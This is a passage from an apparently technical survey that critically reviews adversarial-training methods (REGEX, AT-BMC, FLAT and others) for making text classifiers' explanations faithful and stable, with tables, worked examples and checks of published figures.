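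The REGEX experiments measured faithfulness by sufficiency and comprehensiveness, rescaled so that higher is better for both. Suppose the probability of "negative" for the "painfully dull" review drops from 0.95 to 0.30 when all words are removed, a fall of 0.65. If keeping only "painfully dull" holds the probability at 0.90, those words prevent 0.60 of the fall, and sufficiency is 0.60/0.65 = 0.92. If removing only those words lowers the probability to 0.40, a fall of 0.55, comprehensiveness is 0.55/0.65 = 0.85. The divisor depends on a model's output for an empty text, so it can differ between REGEX and the ordinary BERT.

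On SST, DeepLift's sufficiency rose from 0.42 to 0.71 and its comprehensiveness from 0.25 to 0.52. The F1 score on full texts fell only from 90.1 to 89.7. The table shows sufficiency for each model on its own dataset, with scores for ordinary BERT in brackets.

| Dataset | Random scores | Integrated Gradients | DeepLift |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.30 (0.38) | 0.49 (0.41) | 0.71 (0.42) |
| IMDB | 0.34 (0.32) | 0.53 (0.36) | 0.80 (0.36) |
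| Yelp | 0.35 (0.23) | 0.53 (0.25) | 0.82 (0.29) |
| AmazDigiMu | 0.50 (0.34) | 0.62 (0.39) | 0.66 (0.31) |
| AmazPantry | 0.55 (0.25) | 0.52 (0.27) | 0.82 (0.19) |
| AmazInstr | 0.52 (0.16) | 0.58 (0.17) | 0.82 (0.21) |

To see which parts of REGEX produced the gain, Li and colleagues removed them in turn. These results are for DeepLift on SST.

| Training | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Full-text F1 |
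|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.42 | 0.25 | 90.1 |
| REGEX | 0.71 | 0.52 | 89.7 |
| REGEX without the noise | 0.31 | 0.19 | not given |
| REGEX without the gradient penalty | 0.32 | 0.28 | not given |
| REGEX without either | 0.42 | 0.17 | 90.6 |
| REGEX without the explanation loss | 0.64 | 0.44 | 85.2 |

The noise and the gradient penalty together account for most of the gain. The explanation loss alone left sufficiency at the level of ordinary BERT and lowered comprehensiveness. But without the explanation loss, the noise and the penalty cut F1 by about five points, with a standard deviation of 2.8 between runs. Adding the explanation loss seems to have restored the lost accuracy.

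Removing either the noise or the penalty hurt sufficiency more than removing both, which is hard to explain if each contributes separately. Li and colleagues suggest that the two mechanisms are related, that results vary from run to run, and that the sufficiency measure is unreliable. They ran these comparisons only on SST. The evidence therefore supports using the noise and the penalty together, but is not enough to determine how much the noise contributes.

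### Random words also became more sufficient

The sufficiency of randomly chosen words rose from 0.25 to 0.55 on AmazPantry and from 0.16 to 0.52 on AmazInstr. Random scores contain no information about the model, so they cannot have become more faithful. The model must have changed so that it kept its prediction more often when given an arbitrary fragment of the review. Some of the gain for the real attribution methods presumably has the same cause.

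On AmazPantry, this could account for the whole gain of Integrated Gradients. Its sufficiency rose by 0.25, compared with 0.30 for random scores, and ended slightly below theirs. Its comprehensiveness fell from 0.25 to 0.17. DeepLift did better, with sufficiency going from 0.06 below random to 0.27 above, and comprehensiveness rising from 0.15 to 0.52 while that of random scores fell. On SST, the sufficiency of random scores fell, so the gain there cannot be a general improvement on fragments.

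A further experiment helps separate the choice of words from the model's handling of fragments. Li and colleagues took the highest-scored words from each model and trained a new classifier on those words alone, so that it was used to fragments when tested on them. With DeepLift's top 20% of words on AmazPantry, the classifier's F1 score was 67.2 when the words came from ordinary BERT and 68.0 when they came from REGEX. Ordinary BERT's words were therefore almost as informative as REGEX's, although they had scored worse than random words on sufficiency. The choice of words still mattered, since ordinary BERT's top words by input times gradient gave an F1 of only 48.6.

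IMDB shows the same pattern. DeepLift's sufficiency more than doubled, but the new classifier's F1 rose only from 87.2 to 87.6. F1 rose more on SST (84.4 to 87.3) and Yelp (93.6 to 97.1). On IMDB and AmazPantry, REGEX seems to have changed how the model handles missing words much more than which words DeepLift picked out. The experiment is limited because words can be informative about the label even if the original model didn't use them. In the published REGEX results, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients also have identical F1 scores and standard deviations in all 18 combinations of training and test data. Unless the two methods always picked the same words, one column is probably a mistake.

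### Stability across training runs, not across texts

To test stability, Li and colleagues trained four models that differed only in their random starting weights and compared the models' explanations of the same texts. They measured Jaccard overlap, the number of tokens in both explanations divided by the number in either, for the top 25% of tokens. The overlap was 0.41 to 0.56 between pairs of REGEX models and 0.33 to 0.44 between pairs of ordinary models. In a 20-token sentence with five top tokens, the average pair of ordinary models would share about 2.6 of the five, and the average REGEX pair about 3.3. With the larger RoBERTa model, REGEX raised the average overlap from 0.40 to 0.54.

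The test comes from *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021), which included a control that shows why a high overlap can mislead. On SST-2, the simple-gradient explanations of two trained BERT models had an overlap of 0.63, but the overlap was 0.69 between a trained model and one whose final layers were still random. REGEX does well on this control. Its overlap with an untrained model stayed low, between 0.12 and 0.28, so its models did not agree more simply because their explanations did not depend on what the models had learned.

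Zafar and colleagues state that they studied randomisation rather than targeted changes to the input. Two copies of the max function would pass their test perfectly, since they always give the same explanation for the same input, but a tiny change to that input would flip both explanations. Agreement between training runs is useful to someone who retrains a model and wants the same explanations, but it is not evidence that explanations would resist an attack that preserves the prediction.

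The test also covered only scaled attention, so its results may not apply to the other methods. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found that training that stabilises gradient-based explanations often fails to stabilise attention weights. They traced the failure to softmax, the step that makes the weights sum to 1. Scaled attention combines a weight with a gradient, so its behaviour is a poor guide to how DeepLift or Integrated Gradients would behave.

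Li and colleagues tested whether an attack could change their models' predictions, but they did not compare attributions before and after it. The attack altered contractions and swapped named entities in 400 IMDB reviews. It succeeded on 3.2% of the reviews that REGEX had classified correctly and 11.7% of those that ordinary BERT had classified correctly. Robust accuracy was 90.0% for REGEX and 84.8% for BERT, although REGEX had lower clean accuracy on this sample, 93.0% against 96.0%. Replacing a name is a milder test than the synonym swaps that had changed explanations in earlier experiments.

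### Embedding noise in 2026

Researchers still train language models with embedding noise, mostly to protect their outputs. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) applied one-step noise to retrievers and rerankers, which find and order search results, and to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. The reward model in their main robustness tests had 3 billion parameters, many times more than BERT.

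The attacker edited a rejected answer step by step until the reward model scored it above the preferred one, with a limit of 512 steps. Training with noise raised the average number of steps from 98 to 148 for simple character and word edits, and from 49 to 66 for word swaps proposed by a masked language model. Most attacks still succeeded, with success rates falling from 93% to 89% for the simple edits and from 99% to 98% for the word swaps. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at 63.3%.

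The rerankers gained less. Noise slightly improved their ranking of ordinary texts, but the masked-model swaps needed only slightly more steps (91 instead of 88) and succeeded a little more often. Noise also gave little protection against another attack, which inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage. This attack raised the passage's score in 20.1% of cases with noise and 21.1% without it. Training on texts with inserted sentences cut the figure to 0.2%. So resistance to embedding noise carries over only weakly to real edits of the text, and not to every kind of edit.

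Tamber and colleagues measured attack success, accuracy and the quality of chatbots trained with the reward models. They did not compute attributions, so their results cannot show whether noise made these larger models' explanations more stable or more faithful. Mehrpanah and colleagues attacked explanations directly and included adversarial training among the methods they compared, but their models classified images.

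## Embedding noise combined with edited text in rationale extraction and phishing detection

Since embedding noise gives only weak protection against real edits, some researchers have trained classifiers on noise and edited text together. Li, Hu and colleagues (2022) did this with AT-BMC, a model that classifies a text and marks the passages that support the label, in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*. Sajad (2025) did it with a detector for fraudulent emails in *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection*. Both papers report better explanations. AT-BMC's agree more closely with evidence marked by people, while Sajad describes the detector's as more stable when an email changes.

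### A classifier that marks its evidence

Researchers call a supporting passage a rationale, such as "painfully dull" in "the plot was painfully dull". A rationale is cruder than an attribution because it either includes or excludes each word.

In AT-BMC, a BERT encoder reads the text, a classifier predicts the label, and a tagger decides which words belong to the rationale. The tagger also receives the predicted label and learns from rationales marked by people. But the classifier sees the whole text, and nothing forces the tagger to mark the words the classifier used, so AT-BMC's rationales can be plausible without being faithful.

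The tagger takes neighbouring tags into account but can still start or end a passage in the wrong place. To correct this, Li, Hu and colleagues added a boundary constraint. The model predicts which words could start a rationale and which could end one, then estimates the probability that start $i$ and end $j$ belong together:

$$o_{ij} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(W[H_i, H_j]\big).$$

Here $H_i$ is the encoder's vector for word $i$, and $W$ is a set of learned weights. If people marked "painfully dull", the training loss is high when the model gives the pair "painfully" and "dull" a low probability.

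Marking rationales is slow work, so AT-BMC also learns from texts that have only a label. Of about 26,000 film reviews in its training set, 1,200 had marked rationales. The other dataset was MultiRC, in which the model reads a passage and decides whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. With only 5% of the marked examples, the tagger still reached a token F1 above 40. (Token F1 is 100 when the model marks exactly the same words as people did.)

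### What the edits and the noise each contributed

Li, Hu and colleagues call their method mixed adversarial training. For each text with a marked rationale, they made a copy and edited only the words outside the rationale, either replacing names, places and numbers or expanding and contracting names. They took these edits from fixed dictionaries rather than searching for the most damaging change, so this half of the method is closer to ordinary data augmentation.

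The other half is embedding noise, which is used in two loss terms. One uses noise that makes the correct label less likely, and the other is a virtual adversarial loss, as in REGEX. Projected gradient descent finds the noise in two steps, and training uses the gradients from both steps, not only the last.

Li, Hu and colleagues removed each half of the method in turn. The scores below are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.6.

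| Training | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: token F1 | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93.1 | 47.7 | 63.9 | 54.7 |
| Word edits only | 93.6 | 48.1 | 63.6 | 55.5 |
| Embedding noise only | 93.5 | 48.0 | 66.6 | 55.5 |
| Both | 94.0 | 50.6 | 67.7 | 57.3 |

On film reviews, neither embedding noise nor word edits improved the rationales much on their own, but together they raised F1 by 2.9 points. On MultiRC, most of the gain in accuracy came from the noise, and word edits alone did not improve accuracy.

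It is unclear whether the noise helped because it was adversarial. AT-BMC's published formula limits the length of the whole noise vector to 0.00001, the same value that SMART used as the limit for each coordinate. If the loss gradient has length 1, the worst such noise raises the loss by only about 0.00001. The first noise term is then almost a second copy of the classification loss, and removing it gives classification less weight relative to rationale extraction. This change in weight alone might explain part of the lower accuracy on MultiRC. The algorithm also starts from random noise and applies the limit only after the first step, so random noise may have helped too.

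Other parts of the system affected the rationales at least as much. Removing the boundary constraint lowered F1 by 3.2 points on reviews and 1.6 on MultiRC. Replacing BERT with the larger RoBERTa raised F1 by 9.0 points on reviews and 7.5 on MultiRC.

An F1 of about 50 also understates the quality of the rationales. Li, Hu and colleagues examined 50 examples from the film reviews and attributed 24% of the errors to incomplete human marking. In one example, the model marked both "it's a very impressive film" and "wonderfully presented story", but the annotator had marked only the first.

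Li, Hu and colleagues conclude that robust models lead to better rationales, and they cite earlier work that found a similar connection for images. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that the connection may not hold outside images, where people may not recognise the features a robust model learns. In such cases, adversarial training can make explanations less faithful. Token F1 cannot detect this because it measures only agreement with people.

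### AT-BMC under attack

Li, Hu and colleagues tested robustness by running three attacks on 100 film reviews. Each attack replaces words until the predicted label changes. The table gives robust accuracy, and its middle column shows results for an earlier model that also learned to classify and extract rationales, but without adversarial training.

| Attack | Ordinary BERT | Earlier joint model | AT-BMC |
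|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1% | 9% | 22% |
| TextBugger | 9% | 31% | 38% |
| PWWS | 3% | 4% | 38% |

The earlier model had already achieved most of the improvement against TextBugger, so learning both tasks together may itself help, but it achieved almost none of the improvement against PWWS. The test did not include versions of AT-BMC without the noise or without the edits, so it cannot show which of them provided the protection.

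The published attack success rates do not fit AT-BMC's clean accuracy of 94%. A success rate is the share of correctly classified texts whose label the attack changes. If AT-BMC had classified 94 of the 100 reviews correctly before TextFooler and 22 after it, the rate would be 72/94, or 77%. The published rate is 57.7%, which is 30/52, and the rates for the other two attacks are both 26.9%, which is 14/52. These figures imply that AT-BMC classified only 52 of the reviews correctly before the attacks, which is close to guessing.

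Either something went wrong in the test or some of the figures are mistaken. The paper's most striking result, a fall in PWWS's success rate from 97% to 27%, depends on these figures. With 94 correctly classified reviews, the rate would have fallen only to 60%.

All three attacks were designed to change the label. Li, Hu and colleagues state that they tested whether the classification was robust, not whether rationales stay the same under small changes. AT-BMC's results therefore include no measure of explanation stability.

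### Character noise in phishing emails

Phishing emails often contain deliberate misspellings to get past filters, such as "0" for "o". Sajad trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to withstand this by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing characters in 30% of the emails, altering about 10% of the characters in each. Sajad also added one-step embedding noise of length 0.01 during training, then tested four versions of the model on emails with increasing amounts of character noise.

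| Training | Clean accuracy | 5% of characters altered | 10% altered | 20% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0 | 94.3 | 84.2 | 54.5 |
| Embedding noise | 98.0 | 95.8 | 87.8 | 60.5 |
| Character noise | 97.9 | 97.0 | 96.4 | 91.6 |
| Both | 98.1 | 97.3 | 97.0 | 93.2 |

Character noise produced nearly all of the improvement in accuracy. With 20% of the characters altered, embedding noise raised accuracy by 6 points when used alone, but by only 1.6 points when added to character noise. The model trained on embedding noise alone was only as accurate as a filter that let every email through, because about 61% of the emails in the dataset were legitimate. The comparison favours character noise, because the test emails contained the same kinds of errors as the training emails. Sajad used a single random seed, so the 1.6-point gain could be partly due to chance in training.

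The combined method also did well on a second collection of 39,154 emails, mostly spam and legitimate mail. With 20% of the characters altered, its accuracy was 95.7%, compared with 67.6% for ordinary training. Sajad calls this a cross-domain test, but both models had been trained on part of that collection. The result therefore shows that the training method works on other data, but it doesn't show that a detector trained on one collection works on another.

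Sajad also reports "substantially greater explanation stability" for the combined method. The evidence is one invented email about a threatened account and two edited copies of it. Sajad scored the tokens in each version with LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which estimates each token's average contribution across many subsets of the text, then compared the ten highest-scored tokens by eye. In the ordinary model, fragments such as "ac" rose into the top ten, while the combined model kept more weight on words such as "your" and "identity". Sajad acknowledges computing no formal stability metric.

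The claim is therefore supported only by argument and a single example. Some of the edits also deleted influential words, which should change even a faithful attribution. Even if the difference is real, the comparison included only ordinary and combined training, so embedding noise may have contributed nothing to the difference. A pilot study with 30 volunteers does not supply the missing evidence, because the volunteers rated how clear and concise the detector's written explanations were.

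### When the rationale moves and the label stays

Many rationale models, unlike AT-BMC, have the two-part design that Ju and colleagues used, in which a selector picks part of the text and the classifier receives only that part. When the selection changes, the evidence the classifier uses therefore changes too.

The selector in such a model can leave out misleading additions, which might make the model more robust to them. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this by inserting a sentence such as "The tea looks horrible" into a favourable beer review. An ordinary BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 59.5%, while one selector model's fell only to 88.0%. On hotel reviews, the selector model did worse than BERT, and its accuracy fell from 94.0% to 59.3%. When the inserted sentence called a car "dirty" or "clean", the selector chose the adjective 98.5%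 of the time.

Training on human-marked rationales, which AT-BMC relies on, did not help. On FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against a passage, the selector chose the inserted sentence in 56% of cases without such training and 88% with it. The inserted sentences were reworded versions of the claim, so training the selector to recognize evidence may have made it more likely to choose them.

Teaching the selector what to skip did help. Chen and colleagues added random Wikipedia sentences to the training passages and penalised the selector for choosing them. The two figures fell to 9% and 30%, even though the attack sentences looked quite different from those added in training. Similarly, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*, found that rationale models could learn to ignore over 90% of the tokens an attacker added.

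These experiments were mainly about protecting the label. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, studied attacks that change the rationale but not the label. They tested five selector models on five datasets and measured changes in the rationale only on texts whose prediction stayed the same. All five models were vulnerable, and their selections moved from meaningful words towards punctuation, irrelevant passages and the inserted text itself.

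A classifier can keep its answer when it sees little but punctuation, which points to a known flaw in this design. The selector and the classifier train together, so the classifier can learn to predict the label from meaningless tokens that the selector happens to choose. The rationale is then faithful only in the sense that the classifier saw nothing else, and a reader learns almost nothing from it about why the text deserves its label.

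Neither a stronger encoder nor human-marked rationales prevented these shifts. Models built on BERT generally lost more of their agreement with people under attack than models built on an older recurrent network, although on some datasets the BERT models had agreed better before the attack.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues also trained one of the models on the edited texts from the AT-BMC work, which were meant to make predictions more robust. This did not make its rationales significantly more stable on film reviews or MultiRC, and on film reviews the recurrent version became more vulnerable. The experiment used only the word edits, so it does not show whether embedding noise would have made a difference.

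## Word-importance masks trained on synonym pairs in FLAT

Training on edited texts rewards a classifier for giving the right label, regardless of which words it relied on. A model can learn to label both "a fantastic movie" and "a marvelous movie" positive while relying on "fantastic" in the first and "movie" in the second. Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, designed FLAT (feature-level adversarial training) to prevent this. FLAT learns an importance score for every word in the vocabulary. When an attack replaces one word with another, training makes their scores more similar.

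### A probability of being kept for every word

The scores come from variational word masks, which Chen and Ji (2020) introduced in *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. A mask layer sits between the word embeddings and the rest of the classifier. For each word $x$, it draws a 1 with probability $\phi_x$ and a 0 otherwise, then multiplies the embedding by the result, so the later layers receive either the embedding or a vector of zeros. A one-layer network computes $\phi_x$ from the word's embedding alone, so a word such as "dull" has the same score in every text.

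The masked text should reveal as much as possible about the label and as little as possible about the original text. This trade-off is called an information bottleneck. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a neural network, so Chen and Ji replaced them with bounds. The first bound gives the usual prediction loss, and the second compares each mask with a fair coin toss. Training then minimises

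$$L(\text{masked text}, y) - \beta \sum_t H(\phi_{x_t}), \qquad H(\phi) = -\phi\log\phi - (1-\phi)\log(1-\phi).$$

The entropy $H$ is highest, at 0.69, when $\phi = 0.5$, and falls to 0 when a word is always kept or always dropped. With $\beta = 0.1$, moving a word's score from 0.95 to 0.5 lowers the total loss by about 0.05, so a word keeps a high score only if keeping it reduces the prediction loss by more than that. Without the entropy term, the loss does not reward discarding words. When Chen and Ji set $\beta$ to zero in FLAT, all the masks stayed close to 1.

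This objective pushes the scores of unimportant words towards 0.5, not 0. In a recurrent network trained on Yelp reviews, the ten most frequent words all scored around 0.5, while sentiment words scored above 0.8, even rare ones such as "craveable". A word's score approaches 0 only if including the word makes predictions worse. During training, a neutral word is therefore masked about half the time. Afterwards, the model multiplies each embedding by $\phi_x$ instead of drawing a mask, so a neutral word's embedding is roughly halved. Chen and Ji compare the method to dropout, which deletes words at random during training, except that here each word has its own deletion rate.

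Random draws create a difficulty for training. A tiny change in $\phi$ usually leaves the draw unchanged, so there is no useful gradient. The Gumbel-softmax trick replaces the draw with a smooth approximation. It takes two random numbers $u_1$ and $u_0$ between 0 and 1, converts each to $s_c = -\log(-\log u_c)$, and sets the mask to

$$m = \frac{e^{(\log\phi + s_1)/\tau}}{e^{(\log\phi + s_1)/\tau} + e^{(\log(1-\phi) + s_0)/\tau}}.$$

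All the randomness is now in $s_1$ and $s_0$, and $m$ changes smoothly with $\phi$. For example, let $\phi = 0.8$, $u_1 = 0.5$ and $u_0 = 0.9$. Then $\log\phi + s_1$ is 0.14 and $\log(1-\phi) + s_0$ is 0.64. The second term is larger, which favors dropping the word. The mask is 0.27 at a temperature $\tau$ of 0.5 and 0.007, nearly 0, at a temperature of 0.1.

Before FLAT, Chen and Ji tested the masks on unaltered texts from seven datasets. BERT's accuracy rose on all seven, by 0.01 to 1.3 points. They also measured something close to comprehensiveness by deleting the five words that LIME scored highest. On SST-2, the average drop for BERT grew from 35.9 to 46.9 points. Training with missing words might help a model cope with deletions, so the larger drop suggests that the masked model depended more on those words. But the test had no random-deletion control and did not measure whether the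 explanations were stable.

### Pulling two synonyms together

Masks learned from ordinary texts can make a classifier more fragile. Chen and Ji illustrate this with a model that gives "fantastic" a high score and "marvelous" a low one. When an attacker swaps the words, the mask removes the evidence and the model has to guess from "movie". FLAT addresses this with the objective

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; L_{\text{pred}} + \gamma L_{\text{imp}}, \qquad L_{\text{imp}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i:\,x_i \neq x'_i} \big|\phi_{x_i} - \phi_{x'_i}\big|\Big].$$

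$L_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction loss, including the entropy term, on both the masked original texts and their masked adversarial versions. $L_{\text{imp}}$ adds up the difference in importance between each replaced word $x_i$ and its substitute $x'_i$.

In an invented example, "fantastic" scores 0.95 and "marvelous" 0.15, so $L_{\text{imp}}$ is 0.80. The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 on the original text and 0.30 on the altered text, for losses of 0.05 and 1.20. If training raises both the score of "marvelous" and the probability of "positive" on the altered text to 0.90, $L_{\text{imp}}$ falls to 0.05 and the loss on that text falls to 0.11. Lowering the score of "fantastic" to 0.15 instead would reduce $L_{\text{imp}}$ to 0, but the model would lose its evidence in both texts and the prediction loss would rise.

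The penalty can be very small. In the one experiment for which Chen and Ji give its weight, the best $\gamma$ was 0.001. The difference of 0.80 would then add only 0.0008 to a loss of more than 1, so the prediction loss would do most to raise the importance of "marvelous". The penalty probably matters more for pairs that barely affect the label. Its gradient is the same size for large and small differences, so its effect can add up over many training steps.

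A model can still treat two words differently when their scores are equal, because the score controls how much of each embedding gets through, not how later layers respond to it. Chen and Ji explained their trained models with Integrated Gradients and LIME, so users see those attributions rather than the scores. FLAT acts on the use of individual words more directly than embedding noise does, but its effect on attributions is still indirect.

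### Attacking and retraining in rounds

Chen and Ji first train an ordinary model and attack it by altering its training texts. They then train with FLAT on the originals and the altered versions, attack the updated model, add the new altered texts and train again. This takes three to five rounds. They attack every training text for the two small datasets and a random 10,000 for the two large ones. Their comparison models get the same number of rounds of ordinary adversarial training, which uses the altered texts without the masks or the penalty.

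One of the two attacks was TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. It deletes each word in turn to find which affect the prediction most. Starting with the most influential word, it tries up to 50 near-synonyms of the same part of speech and uses a sentence encoder to reject any that change the sentence too much. If a substitute changes the label, the attack stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers the model's confidence most and moves to the next word. Like TextFooler, the second attack, PWWS, tries to change the prediction rather than the explanation, but it takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary and also swaps names.

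### Explanations before and after training

Chen and Ji tested a recurrent network (LSTM), a convolutional network (CNN), BERT, and DeBERTa, a later model in the BERT family. They used the SST2, IMDB and AG News datasets, and TREC, a set of questions classified by the type of answer they need. The table shows BERT's results under TextFooler. The correlation is Kendall's rank correlation between the Integrated Gradients attributions of the original and altered texts.

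| Dataset | Robust accuracy: ordinary training | Adversarial | FLAT | Correlation: ordinary training | Adversarial | FLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 4.72% | 5.60% | 12.41% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| IMDB | 3.84% | 23.28% | 28.35% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| AG News | 11.84% | 30.67% | 32.29% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| TREC | 37.60% | 40.00% | 55.00% | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

FLAT did not reduce clean accuracy on SST2, which was 91.32% with ordinary training, 91.38% with adversarial training and 91.54% with FLAT. The difference between ordinary training and FLAT is only four of the 1,821 test sentences.

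On AG News, ordinary adversarial training more than doubled robust accuracy, but the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.25. This suggests that training for robust predictions can make explanations less stable. It is better evidence than the earlier comparison across architectures because both models here are BERT.

Ordinary adversarial training raised the correlation in 14 of the 32 combinations of model, dataset and attack, lowered it in 12 and left it unchanged in six. Nine of the 12 decreases were in BERT or DeBERTa.

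FLAT had a higher correlation than both alternatives in all 32 combinations. In seven, its lead over ordinary training was 0.03 or less, which could easily be chance because Chen and Ji ran each experiment only once, but chance is unlikely to explain a lead in all 32. The clean-accuracy figures may be slightly too favourable to FLAT, because Chen and Ji chose each model's settings by its accuracy on the test set and FLAT had two extra settings to adjust.

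In one film review, TextFooler changed "jacquot's tosca is a treat" to "jacquot's tosca is a cure". After ordinary adversarial training, the LSTM classified both versions correctly, but the word most important to its prediction changed from "treat" to "is", the kind of shift FLAT is meant to prevent. With FLAT, the explanations for the two versions agreed.

FLAT also helped against six attacks that its training did not include, though often only a little. Compared with ordinary training, FLAT raised BERT's robust accuracy on SST2 from 35.3% to 37.6% against BAE, which uses a masked language model to suggest words, and from 0.9% to 5.3% against Clare, another attack of this kind.

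### What the ablation can and cannot separate

Chen and Ji removed the entropy term and the importance penalty in turn, but only for the LSTM on SST2 under TextFooler.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 84.79% | 17.76% |
| No importance penalty | 83.96% | 9.99% |
| No entropy term | 84.34% | 8.18% |
| Neither | 84.40% | 8.35% |

Removing either term eliminated most of the gain. This makes sense, because the penalty has little to correct if all the masks are near 1. It also fits a check on 1,000 random words, where the gaps between a word's score and its synonyms' scores varied more without the penalty.

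With neither term, FLAT should behave like ordinary adversarial training, since masks near 1 change almost nothing. Yet FLAT's robust accuracy was 8.35% in this test, while ordinary adversarial training reached 12.36% in the main results. Different settings or chance variation between runs can therefore apparently shift the result by about four points, half the drop that Chen and Ji attribute to the missing terms.

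The CNN results vary even more. Chen and Ji's FLAT-trained CNN reached 42.6% robust accuracy against PWWS on SST2 when trained on TextFooler's texts, but only 14.8% when trained on PWWS's own texts. Training on the attack used in the test should normally help, so the size of FLAT's benefit for any one model is uncertain. The ablation also measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show which term made the explanations more consistent.

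Chen and Ji tried scoring words without adversarial texts by sorting the AG News vocabulary into 10 to 50 groups of similar words and giving each group one shared mask. The CNN's robust accuracy was below 2%, compared with 8.7% for ordinary training. They concluded that the scores should come from the weaknesses an attack exposes. But the vocabulary has about 22,000 words, so even 50 groups would average over 400 words each, and the experiment barely tested grouping synonyms.

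### Comparing explanations of different predictions

The consistency results are hard to interpret because most of the altered texts changed the prediction. On SST2, TextFooler flipped the FLAT-trained BERT's predictions for about 86% of the sentences the model had classified correctly. Although Chen and Ji compared attributions for the same label in the original and altered texts, a model that has changed its prediction has probably processed the text differently.

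Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, argue that a faithful explanation should change when the prediction does. Their test of attribution methods scores a larger change on such pairs as better. By that standard, the rise from 0.35 to 0.44 on SST2 could be a bad sign. Results for only the pairs that kept their label would remove the ambiguity, but Chen and Ji report averages over all pairs. They also did not test whether FLAT's explanations were faithful. Because the attack adapts to each model, each training method was tested on different altered texts.

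FLAT also made LIME explanations more consistent, but they stayed very unstable. For BERT under TextFooler, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.21 on SST2 and from 0.07 to 0.11 on AG News. Some of this instability comes from LIME's random sampling, which can score the same text differently on different runs. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, found that a measure they call Kendall's tau made nearly every attack on LIME look successful, which they attributed to this randomness. But their formula counts the positions at which two rankings differ. Moving one word from last place to first would change every position, so their measure is much harsher than the pairwise correlation in the FLAT experiments.

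Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, attribute explanation discrepancy mainly to the model. They added noise either to the word embeddings or to the output probabilities, which bypasses the model. Only noise in the embeddings changed the rankings from LIME and two related methods. This would support changing the model, as FLAT does. However, if they added the same noise to the output for every sample that LIME uses, it could not have changed LIME's rankings, because adding a constant to all the outputs and rescaling them cannot reorder the weights of a linear regression.

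Chen and Ji's other measure, the overlap between the five highest-scored words, counts a word and its synonym as the same. This is reasonable when "marvelous" replaces "fantastic", but it can greatly affect results. On a set of symptom descriptions, Burger and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it reduced the overlap between two LIME explanations to 50%. When they gave synonyms partial credit, the success rate fell from 98% to 8%. FLAT's overlaps are therefore not comparable with overlaps that require identical words.

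The overlap is not very informative for short texts. For ordinary BERT on TREC, the LIME rankings had a correlation of only 0.08, yet the overlap was 0.79. The questions average ten words, so two random sets of five words from the same question would overlap by about half, and by more in shorter questions.

### When the substitute is not a synonym

Words paired for training, such as "treat" and "cure", are not interchangeable in every context. The two are related in medicine, but calling an opera film "a cure" does not mean that it is enjoyable, as calling it "a treat" does. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, showed people 100 substitutions from each of several attacks, with the surrounding words. On average, the raters at least somewhat agreed that the meaning was preserved for 24% of TextFooler's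 substitutions and 13% of PWWS's. Most attacks change several words, so fewer attacks contain only acceptable substitutions. Hauser and colleagues put the share at about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks, an estimate that assumes the substitutions are independent.

Low robust accuracy is partly due to the attack, because it sometimes changes a text's meaning, and a model that then changes its label may be right. FLAT also trains on these altered texts, so it learns to give equal importance to words that are not synonyms.

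Replacing influential words with randomly chosen near-synonyms during training may improve the robustness of predictions as much as FLAT does, with less work because it doesn't require running an attack. When Hauser and colleagues did this, TextFooler's success rate against BERT on AG News fell from 85% to 52%. Chen and Ji's robust accuracies imply a fall from 87% to 66% with FLAT, although the two experiments used different test samples. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a later comparison of defences, shows that much higher robust accuracy is possible. Under TextFooler attacks on SST2, accuracy was 8.6% for an undefended model, 8.7% and 10.3% for two embedding-noise methods, and 55.0% for the best defence, TTSO.

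A single score per word also ignores context. If FLAT raises the score of "cure" because it once replaced "treat", the score rises in every text, including a review of a medical drama where "cure" is just part of the plot. "Good" also has the same score on its own as in "not good". BERT's later layers process the words together, so the full model can still use context, but the mask and the penalty cannot. Masks learned separately for each input avoid this restriction.

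Another possibility is to learn whether each pair of words in the vocabulary interacts, which *Improving Interpretability via Explicit Word Interaction Graph Layer* (2023) does with the same kind of information bottleneck. Such a layer could link "not" with "good", but the link would be the same in every text. The layer also needs far more parameters, since the 13,838 words in FLAT's SST2 vocabulary form about 96 million pairs.

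## Learned erasure masks in distractor erasure tuning

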